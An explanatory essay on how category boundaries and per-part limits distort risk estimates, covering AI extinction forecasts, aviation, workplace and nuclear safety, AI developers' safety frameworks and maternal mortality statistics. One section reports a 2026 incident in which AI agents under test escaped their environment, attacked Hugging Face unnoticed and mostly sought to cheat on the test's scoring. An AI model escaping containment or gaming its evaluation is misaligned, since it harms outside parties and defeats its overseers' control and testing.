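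Estimates can depend far more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey in which the audience of an event at Harvard University answered nearly the same question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The organisers had added a remark in brackets about AI development continuing "unimpeded", which may have raised the answers, but people who go to an event about extinction are presumably already more worried than average.

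### Equal figures for different futures

Lists of individual experts' estimates usually don't show how much each estimate depends on where the boundary of AI risk lies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives one figure or range per person, from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. The list follows a sentence about extinction risk, but according to the text below it, "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe.

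The entry for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is 46%, his 2023 estimate of the probability that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in one way or another. He gave separate probabilities for two narrower outcomes, an AI takeover and the death of most humans. Humanity could ruin its future even if most people survive, so a reader who takes the 46% as his estimate of extinction will think him considerably more pessimistic than he was.

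In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him more recently as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." This warning can't be used to update the 46% estimate of a ruined future. Although it sounds more urgent, it gives no number and describes a narrower outcome over a much shorter period.

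The same figure can refer to different events. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with people from AI companies, says Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, says the head of a safety team at Anthropic sees a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. The median in the AI Impacts survey is also 10%, but the survey question includes disempowerment and has no deadline, so someone who believes the Anthropic figure should answer the survey question with a higher number.

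### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

All these definitions are easiest to apply when a catastrophe is a single event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risks from AI. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, build up and reinforce each other. Society becomes steadily less able to absorb shocks, until a crisis it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

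An accumulative catastrophe is difficult to attribute because the final shock may have nothing to do with AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a major war has a 10% chance of happening this century and that a healthy society would have a 2% chance of permanently collapsing as a result. The risk of such a collapse is then 0.2%. If years of AI-driven disinformation and unemployment raise the 2% to 6%, the risk triples to 0.6%. Sorting catastrophes by their trigger would attribute all of that risk to war and none to AI, while comparing it with the risk without AI would attribute 0.4 percentage points to AI.

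The choice of boundary matters most for people who expect gradual harm. A forecaster who thinks a robot uprising is absurd but fears that AI will slowly weaken democracies could give a very low probability for "AI takeover" and a high one for "a future that AI has ruined". The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics show a similar pattern, although readers can't tell from their answers which harms they had in mind.

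Surveys also handle sudden events better than gradual ones. The MIT and Queensland study includes gradual processes such as inequality and the concentration of power, but experts considered each one separately and only over five years. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts found it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a slow social change doing so. Considering the processes separately may also miss the interactions between them, which matter most in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario. On the other hand, a single slow decline could fit under inequality, power concentration and false information, and each group of experts might count it in full.

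### The Hugging Face intrusion

Overlap cases have already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Insider.gr, the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know this was happening. OpenAI later invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to cheat on it.

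This incident was a cyberattack if risks are sorted by the means of harm, and a loss of control, at least for a while, if they are sorted by whether people were in control. An accident investigator might call it a failure of containment during a test, much like a leak from a laboratory. Some people will reserve "loss of control" for something worse, because the agents seem to have been after a better score rather than power.

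In the MIT and Queensland study, the intrusion would match the name of the "weapons and cyberattacks" category but not its definition, because no person used the agents as a weapon. "Dangerous capabilities" fits better, since it includes hacking ability and doesn't require a human attacker. "Misalignment" is also plausible. AI developers often set separate safety thresholds for hacking ability and autonomous behaviour, so they have to decide which threshold applies to such an event.

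The attack fell far below the study's threshold for catastrophe. But if a similar one cost $100 billion before 2030, the experts who had forecast AI-enabled cyberattacks could disagree about whether the catastrophe in their forecasts had happened, because the attack would fit the category's name but not its definition.

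## Can every part of a risk pass its test while the whole is too high?

Organisations use categories both to report risks and to decide what is safe enough. They divide a danger into parts, set a limit for each part, and approve the whole once every part is within its limit. With enough parts, all can pass while the total risk is far higher than anyone would knowingly accept. Dividing a risk into parts that each look small enough to accept is called risk slicing, and it can happen without intent to mislead. Safety engineers have dealt with it for decades, and their experience is useful for judging AI developers, who mostly test their models one danger at a time.

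### One hundred ways to lose an aircraft

Aviation regulators have deliberately divided a risk into parts, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes in an appendix to its guidance for aircraft manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In the 1960s, British regulators writing safety standards for Concorde put the chance of a severe accident at about 1 in a million per flight hour and guessed that a tenth of such accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours.

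Checking a design against that total would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the regulators found impractical. Instead, they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

*limit for one condition = (1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour*

A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures, such as losing all control of the wing and tail surfaces. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and still uses the same number, as do European regulators. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, calls the figure of one hundred an arbitrary assumption.

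The FAA calls a condition within this limit "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. If every catastrophic condition is exactly at its limit, the results are as follows.

| Catastrophic conditions | Combined rate per flight hour | Expected accidents in the fleet's life |
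|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 9 |
| 500 | 1 in 2 million | 45 |

Each condition has less than a one in ten chance of ever happening, but a fleet with a hundred of them would have nine accidents on average. With 500 conditions, even though each would still pass its test, system failures alone would cause accidents at half the rate that the British regulators had assumed for all causes together.

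The table shows the worst case, because many conditions in a real aircraft may be far below the limit. If the 500 conditions averaged a tenth of the limit, their combined rate would be 1 in 20 million, half of the original budget. So a long list of conditions doesn't prove that the total is too high. But the FAA accepts calculated rates up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 1 in a billion, so a hundred conditions could in principle all pass while using three times the budget.

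European regulators also plan to apply this limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The original assumption didn't cover these aircraft. If an air taxi has only 20 catastrophic conditions, the limit holds its total risk to 1 in 50 million per flight hour, which is stricter than the Concorde budget. The total risk allowed by a limit on each part therefore depends on how many parts there are.

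### Why the definition of a part matters

The FAA's method sets a limit for each dangerous state and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of failures that lead to it. This prevents a manufacturer from getting a condition that fails the test to pass by dividing it. Otherwise, loss of all hydraulic pressure could be split into several conditions, one for each combination of leaks and pump failures that causes it, each with its own allowance of 1 in a billion.

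In the guidance's worked example, seven combinations of failures lead to the same condition. Together they would cause it about 0.9 times per billion flight hours, just within the limit of 1, and the largest contributes 0.4. If the limit applied to each combination separately, a design could pass with a total of 7 per billion.

The same example includes a component that meets the limit alone but not when combined with another. Some failures are latent, meaning that the crew doesn't notice them until something else goes wrong. For each latent failure, the FAA assumes that it has already happened, then adds the rates of all the single failures that would now be catastrophic. The total should be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. One component fails at that rate, so it would be acceptable alone. But a second component, which fails twice as often, relies on the same backup, whose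 failure would be latent. Together, the two components fail at three times the permitted rate.

Calculations for backup systems also depend on failures being independent. If two control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if a fire that destroys both channels breaks out once in 10 million hours, they will fail together about a thousand times more often than that. Manufacturers therefore study which equipment sits close together, which outside events (such as a burst tyre or a bird strike) could damage several systems, and which design or maintenance errors could affect all the backups.

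Even so, the FAA doesn't rely on calculated probabilities alone. With narrow exceptions, it doesn't allow a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability of that failure. A condition that has happened in service can't pass on a low calculated probability alone. Manufacturers must also assess all the systems together at the end. But the FAA's safety objectives for catastrophic conditions don't limit the sum of their probabilities, and the FAA states in its guidance that the probabilities it uses are not goals for the accident rate.

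The FAA keeps the old number because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. This is a good reason in aviation, because airliners fly many millions of hours a year and investigators examine the crashes. If the parts added up to too much risk, the accident record would show it. That record also includes dangers that the systems budget leaves to other rules, such as engine fragments that burst through their casing.

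### One worker and one task at a time

Employers can split up a risk when they assess workplace safety. The research report *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, published by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), contrasts sound assessments with bad ones in 26 case studies. One pitfall is "salami slicing", in which an employer divides the time spent on a dangerous task among several workers and then assesses each worker's risk separately. Another is to assess only one of the activities that expose people to danger.

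Suppose that cleaning the tanks at a chemical plant full-time carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year. The company's limit for any worker is 1 in 5,000, so the job fails. The manager then divides it equally among ten people. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a tank each year, so the job passes. But the tanks are as dangerous as before, and the chance that somebody dies in one this year is still about 1 in 1,000.

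There can be good reasons to share a dangerous job among several workers. If a chemical only harms people above a certain dose, dividing the exposure may prevent illness altogether. Sharing a danger may also be fairer than imposing it all on one person. But if the danger is an explosion, rotating the staff only changes who might be hurt.

Assessing one activity at a time creates the opposite problem. Suppose one worker at the plant does five unrelated tasks, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Each task is within the limit, but the worker's total risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year, two and a half times the limit.

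HSE's guidance for its inspectors deals with both. It tells them to expect employers to assess the "full picture" rather than each hazard, period or location separately. It also bases the assessment on a hypothetical person, who might be the person most exposed or somebody who works with the hazard for exactly forty hours a week. An employer who has to assess the tanks for a forty-hour week cannot lower the assessed risk by dividing the job among ten people. The guidance adds that inspectors should consider the chance of many people dying at once, because society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. A limit on the risk to each individual would not reflect that difference.

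### Slicing the benefits of safety

British law seems to offer some protection against slicing, because employers who meet a limit must still reduce risks to "as low as is reasonably practicable". They can refuse a safety measure because of its cost only if that cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Slicing a risk into parts can still distort this test. Suppose a sprinkler system costs £500,000 and would reduce four fire hazards, with a benefit worth £100,000 for each. If a consultant assesses the hazards separately, the system costs five times its benefit each time, and the company might reject it. If the consultant assesses all four together, the system costs 1.25 times its benefit, which few people would call grossly disproportionate.

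The distortion may be worse than this, because HSE thinks a company should accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the risk is greater. Dividing a large risk into small ones understates the sprinklers' benefit and also weakens the case for spending more on them than that benefit is worth. HSE hasn't published a formula for how the acceptable ratio should rise with the risk, so nobody can calculate the size of this second effect.

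HSE still wants employers to look at individual locations after they have considered the whole system. For example, a barrier might cost too much to install at every level crossing on a railway but be worth installing at the most dangerous one. Dividing a risk helps employers decide where to act, but a low risk at each location does not prove that the railway as a whole is safe.

A safety measure can also move a risk to somebody else. HSE's example is a fan that blows fumes out of a workshop and into the street. An employer who assessed only the risk to staff would see only the benefit. HSE says the employer should subtract the added risk to the public from that benefit, because the fumes are the hazard in both cases. HSE treats a new danger separately if it comes from a different hazard. For example, screens on scaffolding protect passers-by from falling objects, but the people who put them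 up might fall. The employer has to control the risk of a fall too, and should not use the screens if that risk would still be greater than the one they prevent.

### Adding up the risks of a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers go further than aircraft designers and calculate a total. They estimate the core-damage frequency, which is the number of times per year they expect a reactor's fuel to suffer severe damage. They do this separately for equipment failures, human errors, fires, floods and earthquakes, then combine the figures. They also have to include the times when the reactor is shut down or refuelling, since accidents can happen then too.

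The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, calls this process risk aggregation. Its *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* explains that a plant generally needs a full list of hazards and operating states before anyone can compare its risk with a safety goal. An estimate that omits earthquakes because nobody has modelled them can't show that a plant meets a goal for its total risk. An operator may leave something out if the goal covers only part of the risk, or if the operator shows in another way that the omitted part doesn't threaten compliance.

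The main objection to these totals is that their parts differ in quality. Engineers may have modelled pump failures in detail from decades of records, but have only a rough and deliberately pessimistic figure for earthquakes. Here is an invented plant with a safety goal of 50 core-damage accidents per million years of operation:

| Cause | Realistic estimate | Figure in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failures | 10 | 10 |
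| Fires | 10 | 20 |
| Earthquakes | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 25 | 70 |

The plant fails the test although its realistic risk is half of what the goal allows. Earthquakes also look like the greatest danger when they are actually the smallest, so the owner could spend heavily on strengthening walls when better fire doors would have prevented more accidents. The engineers would have used the figures in the middle column, but they don't have them.

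This is a serious objection to ranking the causes by their figures, but a weaker one to calculating the total. If the total passes even with pessimistic figures, the plant passes, and if it fails, the engineers know which rough figure to improve first. Leaving earthquakes out until better data arrive would give a total of 30 and an easy pass, but that amounts to assuming that earthquakes can't damage the reactor. Mixing pessimistic and optimistic figures is a bigger problem, because then nobody can tell whether the total is too high or too low. The IAEA wants analysts to explain such differences to decision-makers when they report the total.

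### Two reactors on one site

Most nuclear risk assessments have covered one reactor at a time, which also divides a risk into parts. Suppose the limit is 60 core-damage accidents per million years for each reactor, and a site has two reactors at 50 each. Both pass. If the owner builds eight more like them, all ten will pass, but the neighbours will live with a much greater risk than before. VTT, Finland's technical research centre, has noted that applying criteria for single reactors to a site with several is not straightforward.

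In 2011, one earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, which drew attention to this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since studied a site with two nearly identical reactors, their pools of used fuel and a dry storage facility. *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes how the project estimated the chance of both reactors suffering core damage together.

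They warn that adding the figures for each reactor overstates the site's risk, because it counts double accidents twice. If each of the invented reactors has 50 accidents per million years, and 5 of these damage both cores, the site has 95 accidents per million years, not 100. This correction is small, and the overlap matters more because accidents that damage both cores are more severe. If the two reactors were independent, both would suffer core damage in the same year only once in 400 million years. With the overlap, it happens once in 200,000 years, 2,000 times as often.

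To estimate such overlaps, Cooper and Kuritzky's team started with chains of failures that could damage one reactor and asked how likely the second was to follow. In simplified notation, their formula for each chain is

*double accidents = f × s × (c + d − c × d)*

Here *f* is how often the chain damages the first reactor, and *s* is the frequency of triggers that affect both reactors divided by the frequency of those that affect the first. The coupling factor, *c*, is the chance that a failure in the first reactor also occurs in the second, and *d* is the chance that the trigger leads to core damage in the second reactor anyway. The part in brackets is the inclusion–exclusion formula for two independent events.

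Suppose regional power cuts always affect both reactors, and once in a million years one leads to core damage in the first reactor. Let *d* be 1 in 10,000. If the reactors share no weaknesses, *c* is zero and a double accident happens once in 10 billion years. The team used a coupling factor of 0.2 for most failures with a common cause, which raises the frequency of a double accident to about once in 5 million years.

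They set the factor at 1 for some very large groups of identical components, certain operator actions and many earthquake failures, so that a failure in one reactor always meant a failure in the other. They chose these cautious values because records of failures that struck many components at once are scarce. The result for double accidents therefore depends heavily on the inputs with the least data. But assuming independence would also have meant choosing a coupling factor, zero, which would have been much harder to defend at a site where both reactors share a switchyard.

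### Separate thresholds for AI models

AI developers' safety frameworks also work by category. A developer names a few dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for each, and promises particular safeguards for a model that reaches one. Companies revise these documents often. The versions that three leading developers published in 2025 had thresholds in the following areas:

| Framework | Areas with thresholds |
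|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research and development |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and development; misalignment |

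The companies' lists of risks differ and have changed over time. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list and said it would deal with it through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a second list of areas that needed more research. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model that could change the beliefs of millions of people might therefore have crossed a threshold at Google DeepMind, while OpenAI had no such threshold. Anthropic was studying hacking ability at the time but had no formal threshold for it.

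"The model crossed no thresholds" could therefore mean different things at different companies. A company can also reduce the number of tests a model might fail by removing a category, without making its models any safer. This may be a reasonable decision, since a developer with limited staff may do more good by concentrating on the worst dangers. But the dangers in the removed category still count toward the total risk.

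None of the three frameworks sets a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe, either for one category or for all of them together. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does at least cover the total. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to judge whether each systemic risk (roughly, each large-scale danger from a very capable model) is acceptable, and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. The companies write their own criteria, and the code sets no figure for either judgement. The code applies to the risks from a company's own model, so a company can comply without considering the risk that its competitors' models add.

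### Thirty risks of one per cent

Suppose that six developers each judge only their own risk of causing five kinds of catastrophe over the next decade, and each accepts a 1% chance of causing each kind. The 1% figure is invented for illustration. Together, the developers would be accepting thirty risks of 1% each.

| How the thirty risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
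| All thirty always happen together | 1% |
| Developers' risks coincide within each category, and categories are independent | 4.9% |
| All thirty are independent | 26% |
| No two ever happen together | 30% |

The first and last rows are the usual lower and upper limits on a total, and the 26% is 1 − 0.99³⁰. To keep the total at 1% even in the worst case, a government would have to hold each risk to about 1 in 3,000.

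In the second row, the developers' models are nearly interchangeable. A terrorist who could make a pathogen with one company's model could also make it with any of the others, so the six bioweapon risks amount to one. This lowers the total risk, but weakens any single company's claim to have reduced the danger, because the terrorist can use another company's model.

The total risk depends on the number of models as well as the number of companies. If one developer releases ten models in the decade and accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe for each model in each of the five categories, it has taken fifty risks. If these are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 39%. HSE's warning about assessing hazards in a slice of time applies here, because a company that decides on each release separately might never assess their combined risk.

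Developers can also divide up a risk by counting only what each new model adds. A company might argue that its model adds little danger because similar ones are already available. Even if that is true, when every company reasons this way, each release becomes part of the background for the next. If ten companies each release a model that adds half a percentage point to a background risk of 1%, the total reaches 6%. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after judging that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That condition takes overall risk into account, though OpenAI itself would decide whether it was met.

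### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

A developer could fairly object that its thresholds aren't probabilities. A threshold for biological weapons describes something a model can do, such as giving substantial help to a person with little training. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards before release, and perhaps during development. No developer has announced that it accepts a 1% chance of a pandemic, so multiplying thirty such chances together doesn't measure real-world risk.

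This is right about the 26%, which is an illustration and shouldn't appear in anyone's forecast, but it is less convincing as a defence of looking at each category separately. A model below a threshold could still contribute to a catastrophe if the tests missed an ability or the threshold is too high, and a model above it could do so if the safeguards fail. These remaining risks exist whether or not the developer quantifies them, and they combine like any other risks.

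The FAA likewise says its figures aren't accident-rate goals, and aviation is very safe. But airlines can check the combined result of the separate limits against the record of millions of flights. There is no comparable record of catastrophes from advanced AI, and one would come too late to be much use. AI developers therefore need to estimate the total risk in advance more than aircraft manufacturers do, but they have far less data to base the estimate on.

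They could still ask the questions engineers ask about shared causes. Suppose a company uses the same kind of filter to block requests for help with pathogens and with cyberattacks. If someone finds a way around it, both safeguards may fail together, just as one fire can destroy two control channels. In the Hugging Face intrusion, one escape from a test environment led to both a cyberattack and a temporary loss of control. Even careful assessors could miss such a failure if each assumes that the safeguard for their own risk will work.

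Abilities can combine too. A model might fall slightly below both the threshold for hacking and the threshold for acting alone. If it can keep trying for weeks without supervision, its modest hacking skill may be enough to break into a system that a stronger but closely supervised model would never attack. Aircraft manufacturers have to consider each system both separately and in relation to the others. For an AI model, that would mean testing the two abilities together, even if it had passed both separate tests.

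## What happens to published figures when an authority changes its categories?

In the invented example, the panel's figure for AI fell while the danger grew, because the panel changed its attribution rule. Government statisticians change their rules too, but they count deaths that have already happened. The death certificates survive, so researchers can use them to estimate how much of a rise or fall came from the rule change.

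### The pregnancy checkbox

The World Health Organization defines a maternal death as the death of a woman during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause brought about or made worse by the pregnancy. Accidents and other incidental causes don't count. Many maternal deaths are overlap cases. If a woman with a weak heart dies a week after giving birth, her death could count as heart disease or as maternal, and the doctor who fills in the death certificate may not mention the birth. According to ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, research suggested that US statistics once missed up to half of maternal deaths.

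The 2003 revision of the standard US death certificate added checkboxes for whether a woman was pregnant when she died or had been during the year before. States adopted the new certificate at different times between 2003 and 2017. After the rate for 2007, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the government body that compiles the figures, published no official national maternal mortality rate until the one for 2018.

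Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, compared the rates in each state before and after it adopted the checkbox. They found an average increase of 9.6 deaths per 100,000 live births (with a 95% confidence interval of 8.6 to 10.6). They also estimated what the national rate would have been if every state had used the same certificate throughout:

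| Maternal deaths per 100,000 live births | 1999 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| If no state had the checkbox | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| If every state had it | 21.2 | 23.5 |

The rate in each row rises by only about 2 points in 18 years. The recorded national rate rose much more, reaching 21.6 in 2017, because it started near the first row and moved towards the second as states changed their certificates. After adjusting for the women's age, race, Hispanic origin and state, Rossen and colleagues found no significant trend in either row.

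Gradual adoption made the effect of the checkbox hard to see. Suppose fifteen states of equal size each record 10 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, and adopting the checkbox immediately doubles a state's recorded rate. If one state adopts it each year, the recorded national rate rises steadily from 10 to 20 over fifteen years. That looks like a slow decline in medical care, although pregnancy hasn't become more dangerous in any state.

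The checkbox raised the maternal mortality rate most among women aged 40 and over, by 145 per 100,000 births, compared with 6 for women aged 30 to 34. Mistaken ticks probably explain part of this. ProPublica reports that in the 2013 data, the checkbox marked 147 people over 85 as pregnant or recently pregnant. If doctors wrongly tick the box on 0.5% of certificates, 1,000 deaths produce 5 false maternal deaths and 20,000 produce 100. There are more deaths and fewer births among older women, so the same error rate inflates their maternal mortality rate far more.

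Some of the additional maternal deaths seem to have come from other categories. Among women aged 15 to 44, the share of deaths that officials attributed to injury, suicide, homicide, overdose or unknown causes fell by about half a percentage point when states adopted the checkbox. That share rose slightly among girls under 10 and women aged 55 to 59, to whom the checkbox doesn't apply.

### Going back to the old rule

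One way to measure the effect of a new rule is to apply the old one to the new records, as NCHS did for 2015 and 2016. Physician's Weekly reports that NCHS found 1,527 maternal deaths with the checkbox and 498 without it. The rate without it was 8.7 per 100,000 births, but Rossen and colleagues' model gives about 12 for the same years if the checkbox had never existed.

They suggest that doctors who can tick a box may be less likely to write about the pregnancy in the cause-of-death section. If so, ignoring the checkbox won't recover the old figures, because it also leaves out deaths where the doctor would have mentioned the pregnancy in writing under the old system.

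NCHS changed the rule again from its 2018 data onwards. NCHS's *Implementation of New Coding Methods* explains that a tick alone no longer makes a death maternal if the woman was 45 or older. *Maternal mortality in the United States* (Hoyert and Miniño, 2020) gives the official rate for 2018 as 17.4. This looks like a fall of a fifth from the 21.6 recorded for 2017, though the new rule probably explains much of it. It also looks like a rise of more than a third from the previous official rate, which was 12.7 for 2007.

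### How much of the rise was real?

In 2024 the epidemiologist K.S. Joseph and colleagues proposed counting a death as maternal only if at least one cause on the certificate mentions pregnancy. ProPublica and HealthDay's *Maternal Deaths Overestimated With Reliance on Pregnancy Checkbox* report these results:

| Maternal deaths per 100,000 live births | 1999–2002 | 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Official method | 9.7 | 23.6 |
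| Joseph's method | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| Joseph's method, direct obstetric causes only | 7.05 | 5.82 |

Direct obstetric causes are complications of pregnancy and birth themselves, such as severe bleeding. Joseph's total barely changed because deaths from these causes fell while the other deaths his method counted rose from about 3.2 to 4.6.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which includes NCHS, rejected the study, telling NPR (2024) that such methods substantially undercount maternal deaths. For example, if a pregnant woman dies of high blood pressure and her doctor writes only "hypertension", Joseph's method omits a death that the checkbox would identify. Joseph agreed that his method probably counts too few deaths but considered it the best one available for judging the trend.

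His defence works only if the method misses about the same share of deaths in both periods. If doctors began ticking the box instead of writing about the pregnancy, his method would miss more deaths in the second period and could hide a real rise.

The ticks also appear unreliable. *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates* examined 1,691 maternal deaths from 2016 and 2017 and found that about 65% had counted as maternal only because of the checkbox. The most common causes in this group were circulatory diseases and cancer, much as they are among all women of that age, excluding accidents and violence. This is what one would expect if many of the women hadn't been pregnant.

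Estimates of how much of the earlier rise came from the new certificate vary widely. *Population-level factors associated with maternal mortality in the United States, 1997–2012* (Nelson, Moniz and Davis, 2018) attributed 31% of the rise to the certificate and about as much to obesity. A study cited by Rossen and colleagues compared 23 states that had adopted the checkbox with 11 that hadn't, and put the certificate's share at 90% for a similar period.

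*Pregnancy-related death rates by county, race, and ethnicity in the US, 2000–2019* argues that the checkbox can't explain the whole rise, because rates kept rising after 2007, when half the states already had it. This is weak evidence, since the other half adopted it later. The further rise between 2018 and 2019, when every state had the checkbox, is better evidence, but it covers only one year.

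Rossen and colleagues show how to correct a count for both kinds of error:

*corrected deaths = counted deaths × (share of counted deaths that are real) / (share of real deaths that are counted)*

One example assumes that 90% of the maternal deaths counted without the checkbox are real, and that this count finds 60% of all real ones. For the count with the checkbox, it assumes 65% are real and 80% of real ones are found. These assumptions change the 2017 rates from 12.8 to 19.2 without the checkbox, and from 23.5 to 19.1 with it. The adjusted rates nearly match, but the inputs are assumptions from a wide range of published values. For 1999, the same assumptions give about 15.5 and 17.2, a wider gap. With the values from a study of four states (68% and 62%), the 2017 rate with the checkbox would become about 26.

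The new certificate probably caused most of the recorded rise up to 2017, but the true level is much less certain. Robert Anderson, who heads mortality statistics at the CDC, told CNN that the agency had gone from underestimating to overestimating, but that he was fairly confident the increases since 2018 were real.

The method is still changing. Since 2023, NCHS has asked states to verify ticks, and its *Maternal Mortality Data* reports errors in about 26% of the records that states were able to verify in 2024. The official rate was almost 33 in 2021. Tsai's (2026) *NCHS Releases Final 2024 Maternal Mortality Data* gives 17.9 for 2024, not significantly different from 2023. Covid-19 was involved in a quarter of maternal deaths in 2020 and 2021, so the end of the pandemic explains part of the fall, and better checking may explain some of the rest.

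### Counting deaths from every cause

Counting all deaths is one way to avoid arguments about the cause of each. Governments reported 5.42 million covid-19 deaths to the World Health Organization for 2020 and 2021. The organisation estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for those two years, and UN News' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* gives a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million.

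Excess deaths are the deaths that occurred, from any cause, minus the number expected without the pandemic. If a doctor records a covid-19 death as pneumonia, the covid-19 count falls by one and the count of all deaths stays the same. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, explain that reported covid-19 deaths depended on access to tests, the ability to diagnose the disease and the way each country certified deaths. A total avoids these differences, but it answers a broader question:

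*excess deaths = deaths from the disease + other deaths due to the pandemic − deaths averted*

The middle term includes people who couldn't get hospital treatment for other illnesses. The last term covers lives saved during the pandemic, for example through fewer road accidents (Medical Xpress, 2022). Suppose a country has 100,000 deaths from the virus, 30,000 from delayed treatment and 20,000 fewer deaths on the roads and at work. Its excess is 110,000, the same as in a country with 110,000 deaths from the virus and no other effects. So the gap of 9.5 million between the two global figures is not a count of hidden covid-19 deaths.

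Statisticians also have to model the expected number of deaths. If they expect a million deaths in a country and are wrong by 1%, their estimate of the excess is wrong by 10,000, which is a tenth of a true excess of 100,000. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a rival study, combined six models to reduce this problem.

A count of all deaths is not affected by errors about cause, but in many countries that count is itself uncertain. A technical officer at the World Health Organization said that six in ten deaths worldwide went unreported even before the pandemic (Taylor, 2022). Msemburi and colleagues therefore had to estimate total deaths where records were incomplete. India's health ministry objected to the published figures.

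### Screening for one cancer

Medical researchers face the same choice when they test cancer screening. They can compare people who were and weren't offered screening by deaths from the target cancer or by deaths from all causes. Counting only deaths from the target cancer can hide harm caused by screening. Suppose screening finds a tumour that would never have caused trouble, and the patient dies of a heart attack after the operation to remove it. That death may not be counted as a cancer death, although screening led to it.

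In 2002, Black, Haggstrom and Welch compared the two measures in 12 randomised trials. Six trials were of mammography, three of stool tests for bowel cancer, and three of chest X-rays for lung cancer. HealthDay reports that the measures gave inconsistent results in five of the 12. Black argued that if deaths from the cancer go up in one group, deaths from all causes should go up too.

The main objection to using all deaths is the size of trial it requires. The summary *Do disease-specific mortality effects correlate with all-cause mortality effects in cancer screening trials?* notes that researchers usually count deaths from the target disease because they need fewer participants to get a clear result. An invented trial with 50,000 people in each group shows how large the difference can be. Screening prevents 50 deaths from the cancer and has no other effect:

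| | Not screened | Screened | Difference | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the target cancer | 250 | 200 | 50 | 21 |
| Deaths from all causes | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 100 |

The chance variation is roughly the square root of the two groups' combined deaths. The 50 lives saved are a large number compared with the chance variation in cancer deaths, but a small one compared with the variation in deaths from all causes. To show the benefit as clearly in deaths from all causes, the researchers would need about 22 times as many people, or 1.1 million in each group.

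In about three out of ten such trials, chance alone would produce more deaths from all causes in the screened group, even though screening works and every death certificate is correct. The two measures would therefore disagree in three or four of twelve trials. The real trials differed in size and effect, so this doesn't prove that the five disagreements were due to chance, but it makes them much weaker evidence of errors in the cancer counts than they first appear.

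### Where official assessments put AI

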